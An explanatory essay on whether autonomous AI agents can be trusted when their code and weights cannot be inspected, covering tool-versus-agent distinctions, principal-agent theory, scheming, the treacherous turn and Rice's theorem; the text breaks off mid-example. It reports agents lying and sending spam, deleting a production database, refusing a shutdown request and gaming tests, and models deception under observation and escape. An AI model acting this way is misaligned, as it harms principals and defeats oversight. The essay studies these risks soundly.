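# Can an autonomous AI agent be trusted if its source code cannot be inspected?

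## What do "tool", "agent", "source code" and "trust" mean in this question?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending email, spending money or changing files, without a person approving each step. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. The network's behaviour comes from this training rather than from code that programmers write line by line, and the companies behind the leading models keep most of their workings private. Anyone considering giving an agent authority might want to inspect it first, but it is not obvious what there is to inspect.

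A route planner such as Google Maps is a tool. It takes a starting point and a destination, compares possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. The driver can also ask for another route. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent named Saul, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2026 the company put Saul in charge of a small iPhone app and gave it an email address, a checking account holding $250, a virtual Visa card with another $100, and a Mac computer with administrator credentials. In the prompt, the company told Saul to grow the business as much as possible. Over 24 hours Saul made 1,129 calls to other software, most of them commands to the computer's operating system. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, and the company reported that Saul lied and sent spam.

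Some agents also have access to a company's servers. In Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, says that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the cloud provider. A bad route delays a driver only if the driver takes it, but the agent's mistake at PocketOS did its damage immediately.

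### Tool and agent

A much-cited way of drawing this line comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, assessed a research organisation that worked on the dangers of very capable AI, and complained that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The relevant part, which another user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, sets out the two kinds of system as a pair of instruction sets:

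- Tool: (1) from the existing data D, calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P; (2) summarise the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well.
- Agent: (1) from the existing data D, calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P; (2) execute A.

The tool and the agent both calculate A* = arg max P(A | D), the action with the highest score given the data, and differ only in what they do with A* next. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all modern software, and so could choose what the program does with the result. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's question-answering system. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!* it gave its answers aloud, as an agent would, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores.

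Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores routes on things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the result changes the settings. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no reason to "trick" its user because the program as a whole doesn't work to increase any single quantity. He granted that an observer could fit a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how strongly a system favours them) to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, but he argued that no such function drives the program. He expected tools to make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first, but saw no grounds for expecting manipulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute under review, wrote a reply, which belongs with the later discussion of whether building tools would avoid the problem.

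The idea goes back to the previous year, when Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed a two-line program that predicts the outcome of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute, answered that the program would be unstable, because someone need only connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, which would repeatedly query the predictor for the next action and then carry it out. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting.

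"Tool" and "agent" describe a whole system as someone has set it up, and the same model can be part of either. A tool computes and displays an answer for a person to use or discard, and does not choose its output to bring about a result in the world. An agent chooses and carries out actions because of the results it expects from them. A language model that drafts an email for its user to read is working as a tool, or close to it. Adding a program that sends whatever the model drafts and picks the next task from the replies makes the system an agent.

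Commercial products sit at many points along the way. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and had to decide what to count. They required four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality across tasks. In practice this meant, among other things, write access to a computer and at least three actions in a row without step-by-step instructions. They also graded autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or merely an observer. One product can span several grades. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and also acts on websites from the same chat window, so a user may not foresee which request will have consequences outside it. (Engineers call the functions that an agent can invoke, such as a web browser or a payment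 service, its "tools". That is a different use of the word from Karnofsky's.)

### Goal, principal, reliance and trust

A goal is a result that a system's actions tend to bring about across changing circumstances, whether or not anyone wrote it down. This definition doesn't imply consciousness or desire. Staufer and colleagues make the same point about words like "pursue" and "choose", which they use as shorthand for computation. Goals also differ from instructions, since an agent may not acquire the goal its instructions name, or may acquire one that nobody named. For example, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the part of the instructions it has published, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to generate profits. Profit was also the system's goal only if its actions tended to produce profit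 as circumstances changed, such as when a wholesaler raised its prices.

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, and can be harder to identify than it sounds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried out Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. One editor made a fake letter on hotel letterhead that mentioned senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused when another member of staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Rejecting the forgery protected Vendo's principal, but the second refusal disobeyed a principal if that member of staff had the authority to stop it. The two refusals look similar to someone who does not know who was in charge.

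Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, without assuming anything about its motives. People rely on bridges, alarm clocks and route planners. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, so people can rely on things they are not certain about.

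Trust here means leaving something one cares about to a party that could act against one's interests and might have a reason to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what. They usually hold that the person who trusts depends on both the other party's competence and its willingness. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner, whereas a friend who breaks a promise may have betrayed someone. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can betray anyone, which the next section discusses, but the definition used here doesn't require that it can.

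People also tend to trust someone with particular things rather than with everything. Andon Labs gave Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop, a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address, internet access and a view through the security cameras, as the trade site blooloop reports. Luna decides what the shop sells and at what price, which is why Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) likens its role to that of a chief executive. Luna also chose the human staff, but Andon Labs did not entrust their wages to it. The company employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay, and it stated that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, as Lichtenberg notes.

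Trust also involves discretion, so the more closely a person monitors and constrains another, the less trust is involved. A principal who approves every payment is mostly relying on the approval process. Many small-business owners have instead given AI agents more discretion. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents* describes a bankruptcy lawyer, Scott Bell, whose agents sort his email by urgency and sometimes question his clients without his immediate involvement. The platform he uses, OpenClaw, lets users assign goals instead of instructions, and the software works out the tasks.

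### Three things that "source code" can mean

Source code is the set of human-readable instructions from which a program is built. A request for a route planner's source code is reasonably clear, but a request for the source code of an agent that runs on a language model could refer to any of three things.

One is the program around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness. It runs in a loop, sending text to the model, reading the reply, carrying out any action specified in the reply, and adding the outcome to the text it sends next. The scaffold also holds the standing instructions, the list of functions the model may call, and any spending limits or approval steps the builder has imposed. The shopkeeping instructions that Anthropic published are part of this layer. They are a list in program code containing English sentences, with blanks for the starting balance, the owner's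 name and the email address. A reader can learn from them what the model was to be told, but not what it would do in response.

The training code is the program that produced the model. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the output is from what the developer wanted, adjusts the network slightly and repeats this a vast number of times. Programmers write this code and can read it, but the resulting model also depends on the training data and the feedback given during training.

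The weights are the numbers this procedure produces, and they determine what the network does with any input. Nobody wrote them, and they are not instructions in any language a person reads, so calling them source code stretches the term. Still, if an agent has a goal that isn't in its written instructions, that goal is most likely in the weights.

Who can see what depends on where they stand:

| | Member of the public | Business that deploys an agent | Developer of the model |
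|---|---|---|---|
| Program around the model | Only where the maker publishes it | The parts it wrote, and any the platform publishes | In its own products, but not always in its customers' |
| Training code | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Weights | Only if the developer releases them | Only if the developer releases them | Yes, as numbers |

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were fully closed as products at the end of 2025. The developers of the other seven, which included OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had published the framework or harness, the outermost of the three layers. Most of the 30 agents ran on closed models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Apart from the frontier companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models. Staufer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with HubSpot's Breeze, a service businesses use to assemble agents on top of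 OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which its customers will use the agents, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. In such an arrangement, there may be no single party that can see the whole agent.

Inspection means judging a system from its code, its weights or its internal activity while it runs. Behavioural testing means judging it only from what it does in response to chosen inputs. The action logs that many products display are records of behaviour, even when they include the model's written reasoning.

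### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against trusting an agent that nobody can inspect runs as follows.

1. A tool's faults do not depend on who is watching. A route planner with an error in its map gives the same bad route to a tester as to a commuter.
2. An agent with goals of its own may gain by seeming trustworthy. If good conduct brings it more money, more access or less supervision, and these would help bring about its goal, then good conduct serves that goal even where the principal would object to it.
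3. Good behaviour alone therefore does not settle whether to trust an agent. A trustworthy one would behave well, and so might one that was waiting for more authority.
4. Inspection would settle it only if people could read the code, understand what they read, and know that this code is what actually runs.
5. These conditions do not hold for the agents now in use.
6. A principal therefore cannot delegate authority to such an agent on the terms that suit a tool, which are to test it until it works and rely on it from then on.

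Each of these steps is open to dispute, and the following sections examine them. Step 4 covers only what inspection would need, and inspection might not be enough even if those needs were met. Step 6 rules out only one set of terms, so a principal might still delegate on others, for instance with a small budget or with a person approving anything that cannot be undone.

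## Why is an agent with its own goals harder to trust than a tool?

Testing can show how common a tool's errors are, because those errors don't depend on who is watching. Suppose a route planner randomly gives a bad route in 1% of requests. A tester who tries 300 routes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad route (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If none turns up, the tester can reasonably conclude that the error rate is below 1%. A tool can still do worse in use than in testing, for example on roads that have changed since the test, but the tester can address this by testing a better sample of roads.

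Now suppose an agent sends its principal misleading reports, but only when nobody is going to check them. Whether the principal checks 300 reports or 3 million, all of them will be accurate. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the checking changes the agent's behaviour. Unlike the route planner, which produces a bad route by mistake, the agent sends accurate reports strategically, for their effect on the principal.

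It can be hard to tell when a tool has become an agent with its own goals. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a model being trained to write code. Its programmers reward it when the code passes a set of automatic checks. The model copies the checks into its code and handles only those cases, which is easier than solving the problem, and it gets the reward. The programmers later notice that the code doesn't work and penalise the model, which then writes the code properly. The penalty may have taught it to do the task as asked, or only to be more careful about which shortcuts it takes, and the programmers can't tell which from the working code.

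### Hidden information and hidden action

Employers faced this problem long before computers existed. Economists call it the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whom it cannot fully observe. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies the theory to AI. He examines what principals don't know when they choose an agent and what they can't find out once it has acted.

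Job applicants usually know more than the employer about what they can do. This kind of imbalance can spoil a whole market, as the economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 with used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the share of bad cars rises. Someone choosing an AI agent has a similar problem. In Kolt's example, a business wants to use a general-purpose assistant for a specialised task but may find it hard to know in advance whether the assistant can do it. The business also doesn't know what goals the model picked up in training. A job applicant who plans to steal is aware of the plan, but even a model's developer may be unaware of a goal that nobody wrote down.

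The principal can see an agent's results more easily than its conduct. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user can tell from the account balance whether the agent succeeded, but not whether it deceived customers. Kolt adds that what is hard to include in a performance measure beforehand is likely to be hard to check afterwards. An agent that pursues the measure may therefore do worst on what the principal left out. For example, Saul, the agent that Bottleneck Labs told to grow its app business, sent spam.

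The law requires human agents to tell their principals about facts that matter to the job, including facts they ought to have known. Kolt pointed out that this duty is hard to apply to AI because researchers were still working out how to establish what a model "knows" and whether its output reflects this accurately.

### Pay, reputation and punishment

One way to manage human agents who can't be watched all the time is to tie their income to the principal's, as when a company gives its managers shares. An AI agent has no use for income unless money serves its goal. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer might be able to build an agent that valued its own bank balance, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver argues that it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for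 somebody else. The closest thing to pay is the reward that a model receives during training, which does change its behaviour. But people can only reward what they observe, so this method has the same weakness as a bonus based on sales figures.

Fines and prison deter people who value money and liberty. Kolt doubts that they would deter an AI agent that values neither, and warns against training an agent to value its freedom, since it would then have a reason to resist shutdown. Shutdown is the penalty that carries over best to AI agents, because it stops the harm whatever the agent's goals are, though it can be expensive if a business depends on the agent. An agent can't achieve its goal if it isn't running, so the threat of shutdown gives it a reason to avoid getting caught, but it can do that by hiding what it does instead of behaving well.

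Reputation restrains people because they will need someone to hire them in the future. An AI agent may not have this concern, but the company that makes it usually does. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that makers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage, and suggests that these companies could train their agents to take account of it. Legal liability also falls on people and companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law published in 2006, holds that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is currently an instrument of the people who use it.

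Legal scholars disagree about whether that should change. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes using the law of agency as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, without directly applying it to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews several such proposals and criticises them for relying on the common law and leaving out civil, religious and customary law.

Monitoring works in part for AI agents, and in some ways it is easier than monitoring people. Software can record everything an agent does, and researchers can run experiments on an AI system that they could never run on an employee. But an agent may act too fast and on too large a scale for a person to follow. Kolt also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that it is circular to have people supervise systems meant to outperform people. A second AI system could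 do the supervising, but it might have the same faults as the first.

Kolt himself thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who harms the shareholders may be serving his own interests, whereas an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be incompetent. If all failures of AI agents came from incompetence, a principal could treat the agents as tools and test them until they worked. Kolt reported only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, but he wrote before the 2026 incidents described in a later section.

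Eliza Mik, who reviewed Kolt's article for the online law journal Jotwell in November 2025, is more sceptical. She asks whether "loyalty" and "conflicts of interest" are the right words for what may just be badly defined objectives, sloppy prompts or bad programming. These may well be the causes, but the agent could still be acting strategically. If a sloppy prompt tells an agent only to maximise revenue, hiding a customer's complaint from the owner may serve that goal.

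### The child who must hire a chief executive

Cotra compares people who have to judge very capable AI models to an orphaned eight-year-old who has inherited a company worth $1 trillion. The child has no trusted adult to ask, and must hire one to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child goes to school. The child can design an interview or a work trial, but sees no CVs and can't check references. Because there is so much money at stake, people apply for all sorts of reasons. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on Karnofsky's blog, sets out Cotra's three types of applicant:

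- Saints genuinely want to help.
- Sycophants want to make the child happy in the short run, even if it does harm in the long run.
- Schemers want the child's wealth and power for themselves.

Suppose the child asks all three candidates how to invest the fortune. The saint proposes a sensible plan because it would be good for the child. The sycophant proposes whatever the child is likely to approve of. The schemer works out what a saint would propose and offers that, because it would gain far more from getting the job than from giving a bad answer. All three will therefore offer a sensible plan if the child can recognise one. Otherwise, the sycophant may even do better than the saint, who might put the child off by mentioning something unwelcome, such as a visit to the dentist.

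Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, makes the difficulty precise:

P(saint | pass) = P(pass | saint) × P(saint) / P(pass)

Suppose the child initially believes that 60% of the serious candidates are saints, 20% are sycophants and 20% are schemers. If each type passes the interview 95% of the time, the probability that a successful candidate is a saint is 0.95 × 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.6, the same as before the interview. More interviews of the same kind won't change that. They are still worth holding because they screen out people who aren't competent to run a company, but the child also needs to know about the candidates' motives.

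Cotra thinks the training of AI models could go the same way. Developers select models that do well on tests, and models of all three types would do about equally well. Tests are even less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested. Her example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you step on a crack in the pavement. She imagines a model that somehow acts on the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but knows that its testers want the correct answer. It would answer correctly but still act on the superstition elsewhere. Cotra doesn't expect models to become superstitious, and at the time of GPT-4 she thought their grasp of their own situation was probably shallow. Researchers have since measured how well models can tell a test from real use, which the section on behavioural tests covers.

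The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why training would produce a model that is honest only when someone is watching, which seems more complicated than one that is always honest, if both score the same. Cotra answered that they probably wouldn't score the same. Suppose developers give a model a budget of computing time for its experiments and reward it for getting good results while using little of it. A model that secretly uses extra computing time and charges it to another team will get better results, and the developers will reward it for cheating unless they notice.

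The analogy also leaves out that developers shape a model from the beginning, when it is still weak and easy to catch, whereas the eight-year-old has to choose among adults whose characters are already formed. Cotra said that people's intuitions about how this shaping turns out differ widely. Some compare training to bringing up a child who occasionally gets away with sneaking sweets but is usually caught, and who grows up with a general sense that going behind people's backs doesn't work. Others think that if developers reward deception even once in 10,000 times, a model that exploits those occasions will do better than one that is always honest. She considered the question very unclear and wanted better experiments on it. If the first group is right, developers have more control over what kind of model they get than the analogy suggests.

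### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a schemer would behave over time and called this the "treacherous turn". Developers might plan to keep a new AI system confined, watch how it behaves and give it more freedom once it has shown that it cooperates. Bostrom objected that a system with a goal its developers would oppose might also cooperate, if it were intelligent enough to foresee that they would otherwise shut it down or change it. While the system is weak, good behaviour is the best way to protect its goal. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer needs to cooperate and starts to pursue the goal openly, without warning.

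Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's goal scores 100 if the agent escapes its overseers' control, 10 if it keeps working under supervision, and 0 if it tries to escape and fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected score is 100p, so trying to escape beats working only when p is above 0.1. Below that, the agent does the same work as one that would never try. After a year of good work, a principal may give the agent more access, which may raise p above 0.1. The agent would then no longer be under the conditions in which it did that work.

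Cold Takes distinguishes two versions of the problem. An AI system might already be misbehaving and hiding it, as Lance Armstrong hid his doping while seeming unusually clean for a professional cyclist. Or it might behave well while people are in control and differently afterwards. King Lear faced this second problem when he had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters, having only seen how they behaved while he held the throne. Better monitoring could catch hidden misbehavior, but in the second case there is none to catch while people are still in control.

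For a treacherous turn to happen, the agent must be able to predict how its overseers will react, and its goal must reach far enough ahead to make waiting worthwhile. Cold Takes gives the example of a system that aims to gain power only over the next few hours, which would have no reason to behave well now in the hope of getting more power later. Less capable systems might also try too early and get caught, which would give people some warning. Whether that warning would help depends on how models respond to being penalised. Cotra says developers would be in a much better position if they could make a model honest simply by penalising each deception they found, but she worries that the model might become more patient instead.

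### Can a machine betray anyone?

Some philosophers would say the question is mistaken, because a machine is not the sort of thing people can trust or distrust. Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" uses goodwill to distinguish betrayal, which requires trust, from disappointment, which does not. In her account, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you out of ill will or a lack of goodwill, while not expecting that they will. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock, but they were relying on those habits and not on his goodwill towards them. A machine has no goodwill, so on this view people can only rely on it.

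Mark Ryan applied this line of thought to AI in his 2020 paper "In AI We Trust", after an expert group set up by the European Commission had called for "trustworthy AI". Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to be moved by feelings such as goodwill, and others require that people can hold it responsible. Ryan argued that AI systems meet neither condition. They do meet the conditions of a third account, which treats trust as a calculation from past performance, but Ryan considered that reliance rather than trust. He also worried that talk of trusting AI would shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

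Ryan makes a good point that if an agent sends spam, the company that set it running should answer for it. But an agent can act strategically without feelings or ill will, as long as it has a goal and a way of predicting people. A chess program that gives up its queen to set a trap selects the move because of the reply it predicts, not because it has anything against its opponent. An agent that selects its reports because of how an overseer will respond is doing the same kind of thing. In discussing liability, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions.

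In 2000 another legal scholar, Margaret Jane Radin, wrote that people trust computers more than humans because computers do not embezzle. Kolt notes that such remarks predate today's AI agents by decades. An agent can move money somewhere its principal would not, even if it doesn't want the money for itself.

An agent might behave better when it is being inspected, whereas a bridge does not hold up better during inspections, so an agent's good record may be weaker evidence than a bridge's. Calling trust in an agent "reliance" would do no harm if everyone remembered this difference.

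### How sharp is the line between a tool and an agent?

The argument so far has assumed that people can tell which systems have goals. In the 2012 debate over Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, one reader challenged the others to state it without using either word. The reader suggested that an agent has its own goals, whereas somebody else sets a tool's goals. But programmers set the goals of both, so it was unclear how the two would differ in a machine. Another reader turned to Karnofsky's own contrast between carrying out a plan and reporting it. The objection was that reporting is also an action, since a system that could predict people's reactions might choose its report to get a particular reaction. Karnofsky's defenders replied that a tool would work out the best answer separately from how to present it.

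That reply makes the difference depend on why a system produces its output, which someone who sees only the output can't observe directly. The difference between a tool and an agent may also be a matter of degree. Kolt calls AI agents "actors" rather than tools, and Mik asks in Jotwell exactly when a tool becomes an actor and whether autonomy is absolute.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of talking about goals that doesn't depend on what is inside a system. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals, which is justified if it helps predict what the system does. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves better by assuming it is trying to win than by tracing its code. The stance also works for a thermostat, though it helps less.

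*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. The definition is meant to exclude things that serve a purpose only by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

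Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is:

- if it chooses right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
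- if it chooses left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese therefore goes right. So does a clockwork mouse that always turns right, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Now the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mice enough trials to learn this. The chances of getting the cheese by going left and by going right swap. The real mouse starts going left, while the clockwork one keeps turning right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. The experimenter could get the same result by keeping the original cheese odds and changing the ice so that a mouse usually slips.

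Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues think the same is true of most systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished system usually doesn't. A language model's weights also stay fixed after training, but an agent that runs on the model can often change its approach when it reads that circumstances have changed, so it might meet the definition without retraining.

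The mouse has no reason to hide its interest in cheese, but an agent that recognised the experiment and stood to gain by looking harmless could hide its goal by continuing to turn right. This also makes the test harder to use for deciding whom to trust.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is the largest value of

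E[ln π(choice) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does, and π(choice) is the probability that the observer's prediction gave to the choice it made. The observer can assume any level of competence at pursuing the goal, and uses whichever predicts best.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese and 20% of going away, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because it is just as predictable. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

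One of their theorems applies to agents that wait before acting on a hidden goal. If a system can influence a distant result only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer result as towards the distant one. A scheming agent therefore can't avoid giving some evidence of its goal before the end. But the nearer result may be the principal's approval, which a well-meaning agent's work would also tend to produce, so this evidence may not be enough to tell the two apart.

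The score also depends on what the observer thinks to measure, and it may be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something else. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that there is none. The score covers only situations in which someone has observed the system, and a promotion creates new ones. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds difficulties both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states.

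A principal does not need a sharp line between tools and agents. It is more useful to know whether a particular system would act differently with less supervision or more authority, which its current behaviour may not reveal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the algorithms inside a neural network might let researchers identify its goals in a way that would still hold when circumstances changed. In 2024 they thought this research was still in its infancy.

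## Can someone who reads a program's source code tell what it will do?

Alexander Kruel, a critic of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), published on LessWrong, that an AI system could not hide a plan from the people who built it. To gather resources for its own ends unnoticed, the system would have to be opaque to its creators but comprehensible to itself, and Kruel thought this combination implausible. To improve itself without losing its goals, it would have to understand its own workings and predict how an altered version would act. Without that ability it would have no way to check whether an alteration served its goals, and with it, its creators could presumably use the same algorithms to predict what the system would do. Kruel wrote that people have to guess at each other's intentions, but that an artificial agent is not a black box and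 "lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection."

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, called it naive to think that reading source code shows what a program will do, and gave three reasons. Malice in source code may not be obvious to a reader. The code may not prove what the reader thinks it proves, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed with a doctored compiler (the subject of the next section). And the reader may have only a stub left behind to look like the AI, rather than all the code. Gwern also asked why, if prediction was so easy, people couldn't predict the next move of their own chess programs, and why nobody had an algorithm that could predict an AI and was simpler and faster than the AI itself.

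Another reader defended Kruel, agreeing that inspection fails for some software but arguing that programmers can also write software that others can inspect reliably. The developers of a large, complicated AI would presumably design it to be easy to debug, since they would otherwise have little chance of getting it to work. They could then look at the data structures that held its goals and plans. Kruel said that this was a clearer version of what he had meant. Someone else accepted the point in principle but expected people to write AI code the way they write other code, rushing parts to meet a deadline and leaving comments that promise to fix them later. Another objection was that the AI itself, rather than its programmers, might have written the code.

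A programmer who wants to be understood can often write code that others can check. But Kruel's claim holds only if an inspector can also catch a programmer who is trying to hide what the code does.

### Innocent-looking code

Gwern cited the Underhanded C Contest as evidence that code can hide malice. Scott Craver, an engineer at Binghamton University, founded the contest, which challenges people to write short, readable programs in the language C that look trustworthy but secretly do something else. Past challenges have included writing programs that miscount votes, shave money from financial transactions or leak information to an eavesdropper.

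The Underhanded C Contest (2015) set a problem from nuclear disarmament. Two countries agree to destroy warheads, and inspectors need to know that each warhead is real. A radiation scan would show this but also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a detector whose software compares the scan with a reference pattern and displays only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison function that normally worked properly but gave a false "yes" under special conditions that the host country could create. Shorter and more readable entries scored higher, as did those whose trick, if someone found it, could pass for an honest mistake.

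Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won the Underhanded C contest, which was co-sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. In the Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, Craver described the winning code as simple, short and completely innocent-looking, and said that it could fool an inspector into accepting a fake warhead. The Initiative added that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control code, and no consensus on how best to develop trusted software.

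The contest is good evidence that a skilled author can hide a function in a few lines of code. It is weaker evidence of how often this would work, because the organisers were looking for the best disguises and did not measure how many tricks a careful reviewer with plenty of time would catch. But the judges knew that every entry contained a trick, an advantage that ordinary reviewers lack.

The points for deniability matter here too, because a reviewer who finds the fault in such a program can repair it but still doesn't know whether the author was careless or dishonest. Someone who reads an agent's code to learn what the agent is trying to do may likewise find a bug without learning the answer.

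### Rice's theorem

Perhaps a better inspector, or an automated checker, could find every trick. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do, puts a limit on this. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that a very large class of questions about programs is undecidable:

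If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program behaves that way.

Rice's theorem covers what programs do, not how their text looks. A checker can easily tell whether a program contains the word "delete", but no checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. An agent's goals, in the sense used here, are also a matter of behaviour, so the theorem would apply to any goal defined precisely enough to check.

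The proof of the most relevant case starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, which Alan Turing showed is undecidable. If a checker could always answer this question correctly, a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes the text of any program and finds out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G then runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers about it. The checker is therefore wrong about G, so no such checker can exist.

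Now suppose that somebody claims to have a safety checker, which can tell for every program whether it will ever perform some forbidden act, such as opening a safe. Anyone could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program P that runs M on w in a sealed simulation, so that nothing M does has any effect outside. If the simulation ends, P opens the safe.
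3. P therefore opens the safe if M stops on w, and never opens it if M runs forever.
4. Give P to the safety checker. A verdict of "unsafe" means that M stops, and a verdict of "safe" means that it doesn't.

Since no program can solve the halting problem for every M and w, the safety checker cannot exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction with harm to humans as the forbidden act.

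The difficulty with P is different from the difficulty with underhanded code, because P conceals nothing. Its text openly states that it will open the safe once M has finished. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, an unrefereed preprint, gives a version that fits in four lines:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if n is not the sum of two primes, open the safe
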